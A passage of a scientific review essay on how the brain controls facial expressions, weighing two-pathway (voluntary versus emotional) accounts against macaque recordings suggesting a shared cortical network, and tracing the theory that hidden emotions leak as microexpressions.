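The evidence for this system is better for the voice than for the face. The nucleus retroambiguus drives the muscles of breathing and the throat, but Holstege and Subramanian do not list the muscles of expression among its targets. For the face, Müri has to combine findings from several species. In cats and rats, fibres run straight from the amygdala to the facial nucleus. Nobody has described such fibres in macaques, where the amygdala instead connects to a part of the brainstem's reticular formation that controls the facial nucleus. An area on the inner surface of the cat's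 frontal lobe reaches the mouth muscles by a similarly indirect route. Müri also lists strong inputs to the facial nucleus from the lateral hypothalamus and from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small cell group nearby. He thinks humans very probably also have a strong input from the orbitofrontal cortex, though no one has traced it.

| Link | Evidence in animals | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
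| Primary motor cortex to facial nucleus | Tracing in monkeys | Magnetic stimulation and strokes show a working route |
| Cingulate motor areas to facial nucleus | Tracing in monkeys | Inferred from strokes, surgery and electrical stimulation |
| Amygdala to cingulate motor areas | Tracing in monkeys | Inferred |
| Amygdala straight to facial nucleus | Tracing in cats and rats; no such fibres described in macaques | None |
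| Hypothalamus to facial nucleus | Strong input, mostly through intermediate cells | Inferred |
| Periaqueductal grey to voice muscles | Damage causes mutism in cats and monkeys | Damage causes mutism |
| Basal ganglia to facial nucleus | Not part of the tracing work above | Inferred from small strokes and Parkinson's disease |

*Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* (2024), a brain imaging study, acknowledges that much of what researchers know about the voluntary and emotional pathways comes from other species. Monkey studies are a reasonable guide to the human voluntary pathway, because evidence from strokes and magnetic stimulation in humans agrees with the results of tracing in monkeys. The emotional pathway in humans is less certain, because the amygdala's connections differ even between cats and macaques, and we can't assume that ours match either.

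Adolphs treats the emotional control of facial expression as separate from the systems for laughing and crying, which also involve the breath and voice. The two can be active together. The bedside test relies on laughter, so if he is right, a preserved laugh might show only that the laughing system has survived. This would fit the patients with Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome who laugh out loud but otherwise have a largely expressionless face.

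### Does the amygdala drive the face?

Diagrams of the emotional pathway often start at the amygdala. The most direct evidence for this is that electrical stimulation of the amygdala, and epileptic seizures that begin there, move the face in humans and monkeys. But the current or seizure can spread to other regions, and even if the amygdala can move the face, it may not normally do so.

Other findings that Gothard reviews suggest that the amygdala has a less direct role. In one experiment, researchers recorded from cells in the monkey amygdala while electrodes in the facial muscles measured when movement began. Most of the cells responded after the muscles started to move, which suggests that they were monitoring the expression more than initiating it. In another experiment, changes in the amygdala during facial expressions tended to come before changes in the cingulate cortex, although individual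 cells in both could fire before or after the movement.

Monkeys and people with damage to the amygdala on both sides still make facial expressions, but they are less reserved with strangers and make more friendly displays. Gothard concludes that the amygdala may not be needed to produce the movements but seems critical for choosing which expression suits the situation. It could still be part of an emotional route, but it would act at an earlier stage, influencing the choice of expression rather than controlling the muscles directly. Gothard's diagram also shows the amygdala sending fibres to the premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area as well as to the cingulate areas, so emotion could influence the face through the supposedly voluntary route too.

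Another doubt is that people with extensive damage to the cingulate cortex might show no emotion because they lack the motivation to engage with others, even though the path to their facial muscles is intact. Such damage may cause akinetic mutism, in which people hardly move or speak. Those who recover remember the questions and requests that people put to them, and explain that they had no desire to respond. Lack of motivation can't fully explain emotional facial paresis, though, because it should reduce expression on both sides of the face, and patients with this paresis smile normally on one side.

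### Electrical stimulation and laughter

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain with electrodes before or during an operation, which gives researchers a rare chance to test these pathways directly in humans. According to Adolphs, stimulating the cingulate motor region can make people laugh and can make monkeys produce emotional calls. Stimulating the front part of the supplementary motor area also produces complex facial movements in humans, sometimes on both sides. Laughter is more informative than facial movement alone, which would show only that an area has access to the muscles. A laugh is an organised pattern of face, voice and breathing that people normally produce when something amuses them.

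Adolphs mentions the laughter only briefly and does not say whether the patients felt amused, which is an important omission. If stimulation made everything seem funny, the electrode may have caused an emotion, and the laugh could have followed by the usual route. If the patients laughed but found nothing funny, the current must have triggered the laughter without first causing amusement. Only the second result would cleanly separate a motor route from the emotion that usually drives it. Even then, the current might have travelled along fibres to a distant area, so the laugh was not necessarily organised at the electrode site.

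### Release and laughter without amusement

Neurologists call it release when damage strengthens a movement by removing something that had held it back. Miele and colleagues explain the exaggerated emotional movement on some patients' weak side as release, and they think the pyramidal fibres probably carry the signals that normally restrain it.

If the pyramidal fibres also restrain emotional expression, a stroke that cuts them should exaggerate a laugh on the weak side. Töpper's patient and the teacher in the 1996 letter had strokes at the front of the pons, where these fibres run, but their doctors described their laughs as even or normal. The restraint may travel by another route, or its loss on one side may make too little difference for a doctor to see. At the least, damage to the voluntary tract doesn't reliably release emotional expression.

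Pathological laughing and crying, also called pseudobulbar affect, is more dramatic because patients often can't stop an outburst. The traditional interpretation is again release, meaning that disease has disconnected the brainstem circuits for laughing and crying from the cortex that normally inhibits them. But damage might also activate these circuits directly, much as a seizure in the amygdala can move the face without any loss of inhibition. We can't tell from an outburst alone which happened. The evidence for release is stronger when a patient can neither start a smile on purpose nor hold back a laugh, because one lesion could explain both problems.

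If the voluntary pathway can restrain the emotional one, people could keep a straight face either by tensing other muscles against a smile, as when someone bites their lip, or by weakening the emotional signal before it reaches the facial nucleus. A strict version of the two-pathway view allows only the first method.

The emotional pathway can also produce stillness. Adolphs points out that many of the effects of the periaqueductal grey inhibit movement, as when a frightened animal freezes. A motionless face can therefore be part of an emotion as well as an attempt to conceal one.

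Patients who laugh without amusement also show that "emotional pathway" is a slightly misleading name, because it describes only what usually starts the movement. Müri and Gothard both list a third type of facial movement alongside voluntary movements and reflexes, in which brainstem circuits called central pattern generators produce a set sequence once triggered. If laughing works like this, a joke, an electrode or a disease could each trigger the same sequence. The pathway would still be separate from the voluntary one, but activity in it would not guarantee that the person felt anything.

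Müri goes further, arguing from the separation in the brainstem that the voluntary system has no access to genuine emotional patterns, and that people therefore can't produce a genuine emotional expression on purpose. The anatomy supports only part of this argument. It suggests that the motor cortex can't trigger these patterns through its direct fibres, but people may still be able to trigger them indirectly, as when an actor thinks about a real loss in order to cry.

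### Parkinson's disease and the basal ganglia

Small strokes in the striatum and internal capsule can weaken spontaneous smiles, which suggests that the basal ganglia take part in the emotional route, but such strokes nearly always damage passing fibres as well. Parkinson's disease provides a different kind of evidence because it deprives the basal ganglia of the chemical messenger dopamine.

It is hard to make people smile spontaneously on cue. *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease* used the fact that healthy people who whistle at a doctor's request often smile straight afterwards, presumably because the request is a little absurd. The researchers filmed 50 patients with Parkinson's disease and 22 healthy people of similar age for 15 seconds after a whistle. Four specialists then judged from videos cropped to the mouth whether each person had smiled. At least three of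 the four saw a smile in 22 of the 50 patients (44%) and 16 of the 22 healthy people (about 72%).

The team then took the frame with each person's biggest smile and made two faces from it, one from two left halves and one from two right halves. Seven new raters judged the two faces equally expressive for 13 of the 22 patients who had smiled, but for only 4 of the 16 healthy smilers. The patients' smiles were more even because both sides moved less, which hid the slight lopsidedness of a normal smile.

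These results fit the idea that the basal ganglia help to produce unprompted smiles, but they are weak evidence for a separate emotional pathway. The researchers did not test posed smiles, which the disease also impairs, in the same people, so they can't tell whether it impaired spontaneous smiles more. They link the reduced smiling to the general slowing of movement the disease causes. They also call the smile after a whistle a practical stand-in for an emotional one, and some of it may be embarrassment or politeness. The patients scored higher than the healthy group on depression and anxiety, which could reduce smiling, although patients who smiled and those who didn't had similar scores. All the patients had taken their usual medication, so the difference might be larger without it.

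A simpler explanation is that the basal ganglia regulate how readily and how strongly many movements start, including unplanned ones. If they failed, the loss would show most in small unplanned smiles, because someone who is asked to smile can partly compensate with extra effort. Posed and spontaneous smiles would then differ even if both used much the same route to the face.

### Where the routes meet

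Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding*, describe facial movement as the product of several parallel systems that differ in anatomy and function but all reach the facial nucleus. Each motor neuron there responds to the sum of all its inputs, and the muscle fibres it drives are controlled by that neuron alone. If a voluntary signal and an emotional one arrive together, the face shows their combined effect. Any separation between the two pathways must therefore lie upstream of the nucleus.

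The separation is clearest in the brainstem, where small strokes can remove either voluntary or emotional facial movement and leave the other. It is harder to find in the cortex. *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* places the supplementary motor area in both systems, and the amygdala connects to areas assigned to each. Recordings from macaques in *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* (2025) indicate that the cingulate and lateral motor areas influence each other during facial expressions.

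## The case for one interacting cortical network

The idea that the inner surface of the cortex handles emotional expressions and the outer surface handles deliberate ones comes mostly from evidence in patients. Winrich Freiwald's laboratory at Rockefeller University tested it in macaques by recording from both surfaces while the animals made both kinds of movement. In two papers on the experiment, published in December 2025 and January 2026, the team concluded that the cortex moves the face as a single network.

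Earlier evidence for this view came from an imaging study by the same laboratory. Shepherd and Freiwald (2018), in *Functional Networks for Social Communication in the Macaque Monkey*, scanned monkeys while they watched and responded to other monkeys' faces. Vázquez, Ianni and colleagues, in *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control*, cite imaging of this kind as evidence that both types of facial movement engage motor areas on both surfaces. But each image takes a couple of seconds to acquire, which is too slow to show whether areas that are active together influence each other.

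### Recording from a monkey's face areas

The team studied two male macaques, one rhesus and one long-tailed. They first scanned each animal to locate its face areas. One map showed where activity rose when the monkey made a facial expression, and another showed where it rose when the monkey received drops of juice. Surgeons then implanted electrode arrays in the right hemisphere at places that appeared on both maps.

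The arrays covered four areas. Three send fibres to the facial nucleus: the primary motor cortex and the ventral premotor cortex on the outer (lateral) surface, and the rostral cingulate motor area on the inner (medial) surface. The fourth, the primary somatosensory cortex, receives sensation from the face. The arrays had 256 recording channels in one monkey and 192 in the other.

With their heads held still, the monkeys made threats, lipsmacks and chewing movements. A macaque threatens by staring ahead with its jaw open and its teeth bared. A lipsmack is a friendly gesture in which it puckers its lips rapidly and flattens its ears. Chewing represented voluntary movement. Each recording block lasted seven to ten minutes and aimed to elicit one behaviour. In chewing blocks, an experimenter fed the monkey fruit. To elicit threats and lipsmacks, the team used other monkeys, people, videos and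 an animated monkey face that copied the movements of an experimenter in another room.

The two papers analyse different signals from this work. Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) looked at the firing of single cells in *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy of dynamic and stable codes*. Vázquez's paper used local field potentials, the slower voltage changes that many cells near an electrode produce together. According to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*, both papers draw on the same data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

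### Every area took part in every gesture

Ianni and colleagues found that each of the four areas contained some cells that responded during several gestures and others that responded mainly during one. The Transmitter's *Some facial expressions are less reflexive than previously thought* reports that the mixture was similar in all four. The study did not find the pattern that the traditional division predicts, in which cells in the cingulate area respond mainly during threats and lipsmacks, and cells in the primary motor cortex mainly during chewing.

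Each gesture nevertheless had its own pattern of activity across the population of cells. Which cells' activity rose and fell together also depended on the gesture, even though the gestures share muscles. If two cells simply drove the lips, their activity should rise and fall together whenever the lips move.

The researchers next tested whether a decoder, a program that learns to recognise patterns, could identify the gesture from the cells' activity alone. It could in all four areas, both during the movement and well before it began. William Haseltine's *How the Brain Interprets Faces Into Social Messages* puts the earliest prediction at almost a second before the movement. Ianni and colleagues infer that these gestures are not mere reflexes, since the cortex is already in a different state for each gesture before the face moves.

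That early signal may reflect the monkey's situation or internal state rather than a plan for a movement. A monkey in a chewing block can see someone holding fruit, and one in a social block can see another face. Signals related to the situation, or to the monkey's expectation of food, could therefore let a decoder distinguish chewing from a threat. The difference between threats and lipsmacks is harder to explain this way, because the same set of social stimuli produced both. But the early signal might still reflect whether the monkey felt hostile or friendly. Freiwald himself suggests that cells active before a gesture may represent the animal's internal state.

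### Steady and fast-changing codes

The areas did differ in how their activity changed over time. To measure this, Ianni and colleagues trained a decoder on activity at one moment and tested it at other moments.

In a stable code, cell A fires more than cell B from well before a threat gesture until it ends, and B fires more than A over the same period for a lipsmack. A decoder trained on activity from before the movement will therefore still identify the gesture correctly midway through it. In a dynamic code, A might fire more at first and B later during a threat, with the order reversed for a lipsmack. The activity still identifies the gesture at every moment, but a decoder trained on the early activity will misidentify it midway through.

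The cingulate area had a stable code, so the same pattern of activity identified a gesture before and during the movement. The primary motor and somatosensory areas had highly dynamic codes, and the premotor cortex fell in between. Activity in the motor and somatosensory areas also predicted the exact position of the face from moment to moment especially well.

Ianni and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which the cingulate area holds information, such as the context or the choice of expression, for as long as the gesture lasts, and the lateral areas turn it into movements of particular muscles. Scientific American's *Do monkeys make faces on purpose?* gives the example of tracking whether a dominant male has stopped threatening. The inner and outer surfaces of the cortex do have different roles, but this difference applies to chewing as much as to threats.

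### How the areas affect one another

Cells in four areas could all be active during a threat without the areas interacting. To find out whether the areas were connected, Vázquez and colleagues passed brief pulses of current into one area and recorded the response in the others. They did this in one monkey while it sat quietly and made no facial movements.

Stimulating any of the four areas produced a response in all the others. Pulses in the cingulate area had modest effects on the other three, and these effects reached the somatosensory cortex about ten milliseconds later than the lateral motor areas. Pulses in the primary motor cortex had a strong effect on the cingulate area. This imbalance is hard to interpret because current can also excite the end of an incoming fibre and send a signal backwards along it, so the strong response doesn't prove that the motor cortex normally drives the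 cingulate area. The connection between the cingulate and lateral areas is still well supported, and fits what anatomists had already traced.

Showing that the areas use these connections when the face moves took a different method. Vázquez and colleagues divided each movement into half-second pieces and measured how far one area's rhythm ran ahead of the other's in each piece, as an angle θ. They then compared every pair of pieces, *j* and *k*, and calculated

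PPC = the average of cos(θ*ⱼ* − θ*ₖ*) over all pairs.

Pairwise phase consistency (PPC) equals 1 if one rhythm always leads the other by the same amount and is close to 0 if the lead varies at random.

The cingulate and lateral areas were coupled during all three movements, but at different frequencies. The coupling was mainly in the alpha and beta ranges (8 to 40 Hz) during threats and lipsmacks, and mostly below 10 Hz during chewing. The two lateral motor areas, by contrast, were coupled to each other about as strongly during chewing as during the emotional gestures.

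To estimate the direction of influence, the team used Granger causality, which measures whether the recent past of one signal helps predict a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Influence appeared to run both ways between the surfaces. The influence of the cingulate area on the lateral areas was stronger during threats than during lipsmacks, and significantly stronger during threats than during chewing.

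Neither of these measures can rule out a hidden third source driving both surfaces. The amygdala, which sends fibres to both, could synchronise their activity without either influencing the other. The stimulation results make direct influence plausible, but they come from a monkey at rest.

A defender of two pathways could point out that, in these measurements, the cingulate area was more closely tied to the rest of the network when the gesture was emotional. The results are compatible with an "emotional cortex" if that means an area that matters more for emotional expressions, but they count against an area that works alone and only on emotional expressions.

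### How far the conclusion reaches

Ianni and colleagues write that their results overturn the "classic view" of an emotional medial cortex and a voluntary lateral one. Vázquez and colleagues reject "independent (medial/lateral) functional streams". Their March 2025 preprint contrasted this conclusion with the "dominant neuropsychological dogma" without qualification. In the published version, the abstract no longer mentions dogma, and the conclusion applies "at the cortical level". The narrower claim fits the recordings better, because the team did not record from the amygdala, thalamus, basal ganglia or brainstem, which they leave to future work.

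The restriction matters because the patient evidence did not mainly concern the cortex. Vázquez and colleagues describe the traditional view as a contrast between strokes on the outer and inner surfaces, and cite the 1992 series by Hopf and colleagues. But most of the patients with emotional facial paresis in that series had damage to the thalamus, and none had damage listed in the cingulate cortex. The monkey experiments can therefore refute the division between the two surfaces without explaining most of those cases.

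The choice of recording sites may also have biased the result. The surgeons aimed for places active in both expressions and drinking, so a patch of cortex active only in expressions would not have qualified. The rule was sensible because it helped exclude places that responded to body movements, but it makes the finding that every area takes part in every gesture less surprising. The recordings show that each area has a region where the movements mix, but not that the whole area is like that.

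The team recorded from the rostral cingulate area, but they also left out the supplementary motor area and the caudal cingulate area, on which Müri's explanation of volitional facial paresis depends.

### Is chewing a posed movement?

In the terms used for patients, chewing is neither posed nor spontaneous. Unlike a patient showing their teeth at a doctor's request, a monkey chewing fruit is making a rhythmic movement that, once started, needs little attention and no decision to move the face. Chewing also depends heavily on the jaw muscles, which the facial nucleus does not drive.

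It is also uncertain whether the expressions classed as emotional in this comparison are purely emotional. Vázquez and colleagues note that lipsmacking may be an evolutionary forerunner of speech and may have both emotional and voluntary components. In *Making faces*, a commentary published alongside the paper by Ianni and colleagues, Waller and Whitehouse (2026) consider whether macaques plan their expressions. If macaques do, the expressions may be "tools for social influence" more than readouts of a feeling. Freiwald has said that emotional expressions may be more voluntary than scientists had thought.

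This interpretation may well be correct, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of the two-pathway view. If the monkeys made threats partly on purpose, the team compared two partly voluntary movements, and both would be expected to engage the voluntary areas. To show that purely emotional movement uses those areas, the researchers would need an expression the monkey could not have chosen to make. Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who readily accepts that macaques use their faces strategically, told Scientific American that he doubts staged encounters in a laboratory can capture how they really communicate.

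Human studies partly fill this gap, because people can pose expressions. Vázquez and colleagues cite recordings in which the human primary motor cortex was active during both smiling and speech. *Neuronal correlates of voluntary facial movements* describes an imaging study that compared a posed smile with smiling or laughing at comics. The posed smile produced more blood flow in the face area of the left primary motor cortex and in the supplementary motor areas on both sides. This is a difference in degree, and the supplementary motor area lies on the inner surface of the cortex, where the traditional division would have placed emotion. The participants may also have smiled harder when asked to pose.

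### Taking part and being necessary

Sebastian Korb, a psychologist at the University of Essex, raised a more basic objection when The Transmitter asked him about the results. He pointed to patients who can still smile with both sides of the face after damage to the lateral motor areas. An area that is active during every smile may therefore not be necessary for smiling.

A brain area can carry a signal about a movement without producing it. It may receive a copy of a command from elsewhere, register how the skin is stretching, or prepare for whatever comes next. In the experiment, researchers could also identify the gestures from activity in the somatosensory cortex, but few people would conclude that this area is as responsible for a threat gesture as the motor cortex is. Michael Platt, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Transmitter that what an area does is different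 from what information is available there.

Activity in a cortical area also doesn't show how much of a movement that area controls. *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement* reports recordings from 595 cells in the tongue and jaw area of the primary motor cortex, and 328 in a second motor area, while mice licked for water. Activity in both areas changed sharply as a bout of licking began, but most of the change was brief. The cortex may help start a rhythmic movement that other circuits then keep going. Chewing and lipsmacking are both rhythmic, so an area could be active during both without controlling most of either movement.

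The objection is weaker as a defence of strict separation, because an area may normally contribute to a smile even if the smile can survive damage to that area. Whether it does depends on how much spare capacity the system has.

### A double dissociation from a shared network

The psychologist David Plaut showed that damage to a shared network can produce a double dissociation. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), he examined an artificial neural network that converted written words into their meanings and then into their pronunciations. Half the words were concrete, such as names of objects, and half were abstract. The network had no separate part for either kind. Every word used a direct pathway from spelling to meaning, then a "clean-up" circuit that pulled a slightly wrong meaning towards the nearest right one.

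Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up circuit impaired concrete words more. Concrete words had richer meanings, with more features that supported each other, so the clean-up circuit could often correct the direct pathway's errors on them. As a result, concrete words depended more on that circuit. A neuropsychologist who saw only the errors might have inferred separate stores for concrete and abstract words.

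Something similar could happen in the face. Suppose the lateral and medial areas both send signals to the facial nucleus for every smile, but in unequal amounts, and that the total signal for a healthy smile is 100. Suppose also that the mouth doesn't move at a signal of 30 or less, moves fully at 60 or more, and moves in proportion between the two. These numbers are invented, but motor neurons do need a minimum input to fire, and muscles do have a maximum pull.

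| | Posed smile | Spontaneous smile |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from lateral areas | 70 | 35 |
| Signal from medial areas | 30 | 65 |
| Signal left after lateral damage | 30 | 65 |
| Movement after lateral damage | None | Full |
| Signal left after medial damage | 70 | 35 |
| Movement after medial damage | Full | One-sixth |

The lateral and medial areas each contribute to both posed and spontaneous smiles, as the monkey recordings suggest. Yet a doctor would find that lateral damage abolished the posed smile and left the spontaneous one looking normal, even though the spontaneous smile had lost 35% of its signal. After medial damage, the doctor would find the posed smile normal and the spontaneous one nearly abolished.

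So a double dissociation requires some specialisation, but not two separate pathways. If the lateral and medial areas each supplied half the signal for both kinds of smile, losing either group would weaken both kinds equally. Plaut's network was also specialised, since its direct pathway and its clean-up circuit did different jobs. But he showed that the specialisation need not follow the observer's categories.

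The cortical face areas might divide their work according to how their activity changes over time. A laugh may need only a steady signal to set off a sequence organised in the brainstem, which would suit the stable activity in the cingulate area. Baring the teeth exactly as far as a doctor asks may need constant adjustment, which would suit the more changeable activity in the lateral areas. Alternatively, the division might depend on what prompts the movement. Gothard describes the premotor cortex as starting movements in response to outside cues and the supplementary motor area as starting those that come from within. Either arrangement could look like a division between will and emotion in a clinical examination, but nobody has tested either on patients.

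Plaut also lesioned the network many times, keeping the size and location the same, and the effects varied. He took this as a warning against building theories on single patients. The warning applies to much of the literature on facial paresis, though less to the evidence from lesion locations.

### An account that fits both kinds of evidence

The numerical example does not explain why strokes in the front of the pons spared the patients' facial movements in laughter. The fibres from all the cortical face areas have probably mixed by that point, so the stroke should have weakened a laugh as much as a posed smile, however much each area contributes to each expression.

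The simplest account that covers both kinds of evidence combines the cortical network with another source of input, which reaches the facial nucleus through the rear of the brainstem. On this account, several cortical areas prepare both posed and spontaneous movements, contribute to them unequally and influence each other. A posed movement then depends almost entirely on the fibres that descend from the cortex, while a laugh also draws on the amygdala, the hypothalamus and other structures beneath the cortex, and can occur without those fibres. This account would largely keep the network view of the cortex and the two-pathway view of the brainstem.

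Some people with Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome can still laugh out loud although their faces are otherwise expressionless. This fits the combination better than it fits either view alone. If emotional expression had its own complete pathway, the small expressions of ordinary conversation should survive along with the laugh. These patients have lost the lateral areas on both sides. If those areas normally contribute to both kinds of expression, losing them would leave only strong signals from below the cortex able to move the face, which would explain why the small expressions disappear. Low mood could also explain why these patients show so little expression in conversation.

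In a review published eight months after the work by Ianni and colleagues, Adolphs still lists separate voluntary and emotional inputs to the facial nucleus, with the emotional ones coming mostly from beneath the cortex. But he writes that cortical regions can "reach down" into the emotional circuits, most obviously when adults regulate their emotions. So even the circuits below the cortex need not be independent of it.

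De Negri, Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inside the frontal face network* that the frontal cortex has distinct emotional and motor circuits. But they studied how the brain responds to seeing other people's expressions, and areas that process emotion and movement separately when someone watches a face could still work together when that person makes an expression.

### An experiment that could decide

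Platt suggests manipulating the signals instead of only recording them. Researchers can silence a small region of a monkey's cortex for a few hours by injecting a drug such as muscimol, then watch the face and let the animal recover. Unlike a stroke, the drug leaves the fibres passing through the region largely intact, and researchers can test the same monkey with different areas silenced on different days.

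The monkeys would need a better voluntary movement than chewing. A trainer could teach them to bare their teeth for a reward when a light comes on, and researchers could choose threat expressions in which the same muscles pull equally hard. If they silenced areas in one hemisphere and measured movement on the opposite side of the mouth, the result would be different under each account.

| Areas silenced | Separate cortical pathways | Shared cortex, no other source | Shared cortex plus a route from below |
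|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | Trained movement weak, threat normal | Both weaker, trained movement more so | Trained movement weak, threat slightly weaker |
| Medial | Threat weak, trained movement normal | Both weaker, threat more so | Trained movement slightly weaker, threat weaker |
| Lateral and medial | Both fail | Both fail | Trained movement fails, threat partly survives |

The last row would separate the cortex from everything below it, and it is the closest match to a stroke in the front of the pons.

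Spare capacity could hide the small losses in the other rows, as it does in the numerical example. Combining a large disturbance with a small one gets around this. In the example, removing a fifth of the medial signal reduces the total signal for a healthy spontaneous smile from 100 to 87, and the smile still looks normal. If the lateral areas are already silent, the same loss reduces the signal from 65 to 52, and the mouth moves only about three-quarters as far. If the pathways were fully separate, silencing the lateral areas first would not change how much medial loss a threat expression could withstand.

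## The claim that leakage is the emotional pathway escaping control

Psychologists who study deception have applied the same anatomy to healthy people who are trying to hide an emotion, which none of the patients or monkeys described so far was doing. Matsumoto and Hwang (2011) make the link most directly in *Evidence for training the ability to read microexpressions of emotion*. They write that when people feel something intensely but need to control their faces, the voluntary and emotional pathways probably both become active and compete for control of the face in a "tug of war". The emotion then slips out as a microexpression, a facial expression that lasts about half a second or less.

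This account claims that hidden emotions show on healthy faces, and that they show because a separate pathway carries them. Researchers can check the first claim by filming faces with a good camera, but the footage is much weaker evidence for the second.

### Darwin and the will

The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1872 that when people partly repress a habitual expression, the muscles "least under the separate control of the will" are the most likely to move anyway. He added that suppressing one movement can require other slight movements, which are also expressive. For example, a person may bite their lip to hold back a laugh.

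ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) credit Darwin with a further suggestion, that people who fake an emotion will fail to contract some of the muscles involved. Together, the suggestions that people can't fully suppress some movements and can't produce others on purpose make up the "inhibition hypothesis", a name that comes from Ekman. The two need separate tests. Almost anyone can raise the corners of the mouth for a photograph, yet those same corners can be very hard to keep down when something is funny.

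Darwin compared muscles, and the hypothesis doesn't depend on how signals reach them. A muscle could be hard to restrain because few cells in the motor cortex drive it, because people rarely practise controlling it, or because emotion drives it strongly. Only the last reason suggests a separate emotional input.

### What Ekman and Friesen argued in 1969

Ekman and Friesen quoted Darwin's remark and complained that he hadn't specified which movements escape control. They said they would base their own answer largely on neuroanatomy, but by this they meant differences between the face, the hands and the feet.

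They ranked these parts of the body by "sending capacity", which covers how fast a part can move, how many distinguishable patterns it can make and how easily other people can see it. The face ranked highest, and the legs and feet lowest. Other people therefore look at the face and comment on it, but rarely mention someone's feet. As a result, people learn to keep track of their own faces but can neglect their feet.

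Someone hiding a feeling will control the face most carefully. Ekman and Friesen predicted that the legs and feet would give away the most and the face the least, apart from microexpressions. A person might smile pleasantly while tearing at a fingernail.

They mentioned dual control of the face only once, in passing, saying that involuntary as well as voluntary events can activate its muscles. They used this to help explain why people may have to monitor their faces so closely. They did not describe separate nerve routes or use them to explain leakage.

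They explained microexpressions by how quickly the face moves. An expression can begin before the person is fully aware of it, and the person then cuts it short. They also expected some complete but very brief expressions that the person never notices, mainly in people who are deceiving themselves. In both kinds, an emotion must start the movement without the person deciding to make it, but the signal could still reach the muscles by the same route as deliberate movements.

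The experiments in the paper tested whether the body reveals more than the face. Ekman and Friesen had films of 120 short interviews with 40 female psychiatric inpatients, but they could be certain in only three interviews that the patient was deceiving and specify what she was concealing. One of these patients had entered hospital with depression and angry outbursts, and was now claiming to feel better than she did. Eighteen people watched a silent film of her head, while 28 others saw only her body. Of those who saw her head, 50% described her as friendly and 44% as tense. Of those who saw her body, 14% described her as friendly and 82% as tense.

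But nearly everyone in both groups thought she was anxious. Ekman and Friesen attributed this to the end of the film, when she stopped pretending and cried openly. They acknowledged that their studies did not test the theory directly, and they did not compare microexpressions with longer expressions.

They also predicted that people would leak less once they knew about leakage. Someone who had read the paper could start watching their own hands and feet, and people could use videotape to train themselves to lie better. In their view, actors and dancers already leaked less because coaches and audiences had taught them what their bodies were doing. This prediction makes sense if leakage comes from inattention, but knowing about leakage should help much less if it comes from a pathway that the will can't reach.

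In the 1969 theory, the face is the part of the body that people monitor best. Some later researchers said instead that the face is harder to monitor and control than the rest of the body. Dalhousie University (2008) quoted the psychologist Stephen Porter as saying that, unlike body language, "you can't monitor or completely control" what happens on your face.

### How the nerve pathways entered the explanation

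Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan (1988) summarised the 1969 paper as arguing that involuntary expressions might leak despite a liar's efforts at disguise. This is a fair description of microexpressions, but it leaves out feedback and attention, which were the 1969 paper's main explanation of leakage.

The anatomical account came from William Rinn's 1984 review, *The Neuropsychology of Facial Expression*, which psychologists still cite for the two pathways. Matsumoto and Hwang (2011) follow it, assigning voluntary movements to the pyramidal tract and emotional ones to the extrapyramidal tract. Ekman, writing with Matsumoto in 2008, also attributed voluntary and involuntary expressions to different neural tracts. The tracing work in monkeys shows that this account is too simple.

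Ekman, in *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, goes further and proposes that every facial expression of emotion is involuntary. He writes that whenever an emotion occurs, impulses go to the facial muscles, and "there is no choice about that". People can choose only to interfere by interrupting or damping the muscles' action, sometimes until nothing is visible.

Part of this claim is a matter of definition. Ekman treats expressions of emotion as a subset of facial movements, so a deliberate smile for a photograph doesn't count as one. The part about impulses is empirical, but it is hard to test on film. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (Burgoon, 2018) describes an experiment in which people watched the axe scene from *The Shining*. Of the 14 who reported feeling only disgust, one made the facial movements that Ekman's coding system assigns to disgust. None of the 11 who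 reported surprise made the movements for surprise, though both people who reported fear showed it.

Ekman could reply that the other viewers' muscles moved too weakly to see, or that they damped their expressions out of habit. Electrodes on the skin could test the first reply, because they detect muscle activity too faint for a camera. The second is harder to rule out, because if the brain can weaken the signal before it reaches the muscles, the electrodes might record nothing even when the emotion had produced a signal.

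The tug of war doesn't explain why leakage should be brief. The chapter *Microexpressions and deception* attributes the brevity to conflicting signals in the pyramidal and extrapyramidal systems. But two opposing signals could just as well settle into a balance, leaving a faint smile for as long as the joke lasts. For the expression to be brief, the balance has to change quickly, perhaps because the emotional signal arrives before the restraining one. That delay would then explain the brevity, and it could arise whether or not the signals used separate pathways.

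### Matsumoto's model of 2023

By 2023 Matsumoto had moved away from the idea that two tracts compete for control of the face. Matsumoto and Wilson still accept that there are two tracts, but argue that structures in and beneath the cortex both drive all nonverbal behaviour, including the voice, hands and posture. They think neither tract is solely responsible for most movements, because the two systems are heavily connected and signals travel quickly.

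In Matsumoto and Wilson's model, the brain first evaluates an event without the person's awareness and, if the event seems to call for action, prepares the whole body at once. The face, voice, hands and posture therefore start out coordinated. The reaction then enters what they call the conscious field, where cultural rules, goals and the situation influence what the person does next. At this stage people can manage each part separately, so someone may keep their face still while their voice shakes.

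One piece of evidence is that people start to react to a sudden loud noise after an average of 54 milliseconds, which is too soon for a conscious decision. But a startle may be closer to a reflex than to an emotion such as anger or grief. The other main evidence comes from athletes who had just won or lost an Olympic medal match. Their immediate expressions were similar across cultures and between blind and sighted athletes. Cultural differences appeared, on average, less than a second later.

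The athletes' faces fit a quick reaction followed by learned control, though this evidence can't show which nerve fibres carried either. Matsumoto and Wilson also doubt that researchers can use speed to tell voluntary expressions from involuntary ones, because well-practised social behaviour can become just as automatic. In their model, leakage could be the start of a reaction the person hasn't yet controlled, or a movement in a part of the body they aren't controlling. This model is closer to the 1969 theory than to the tug of war.

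### Looking for microexpressions

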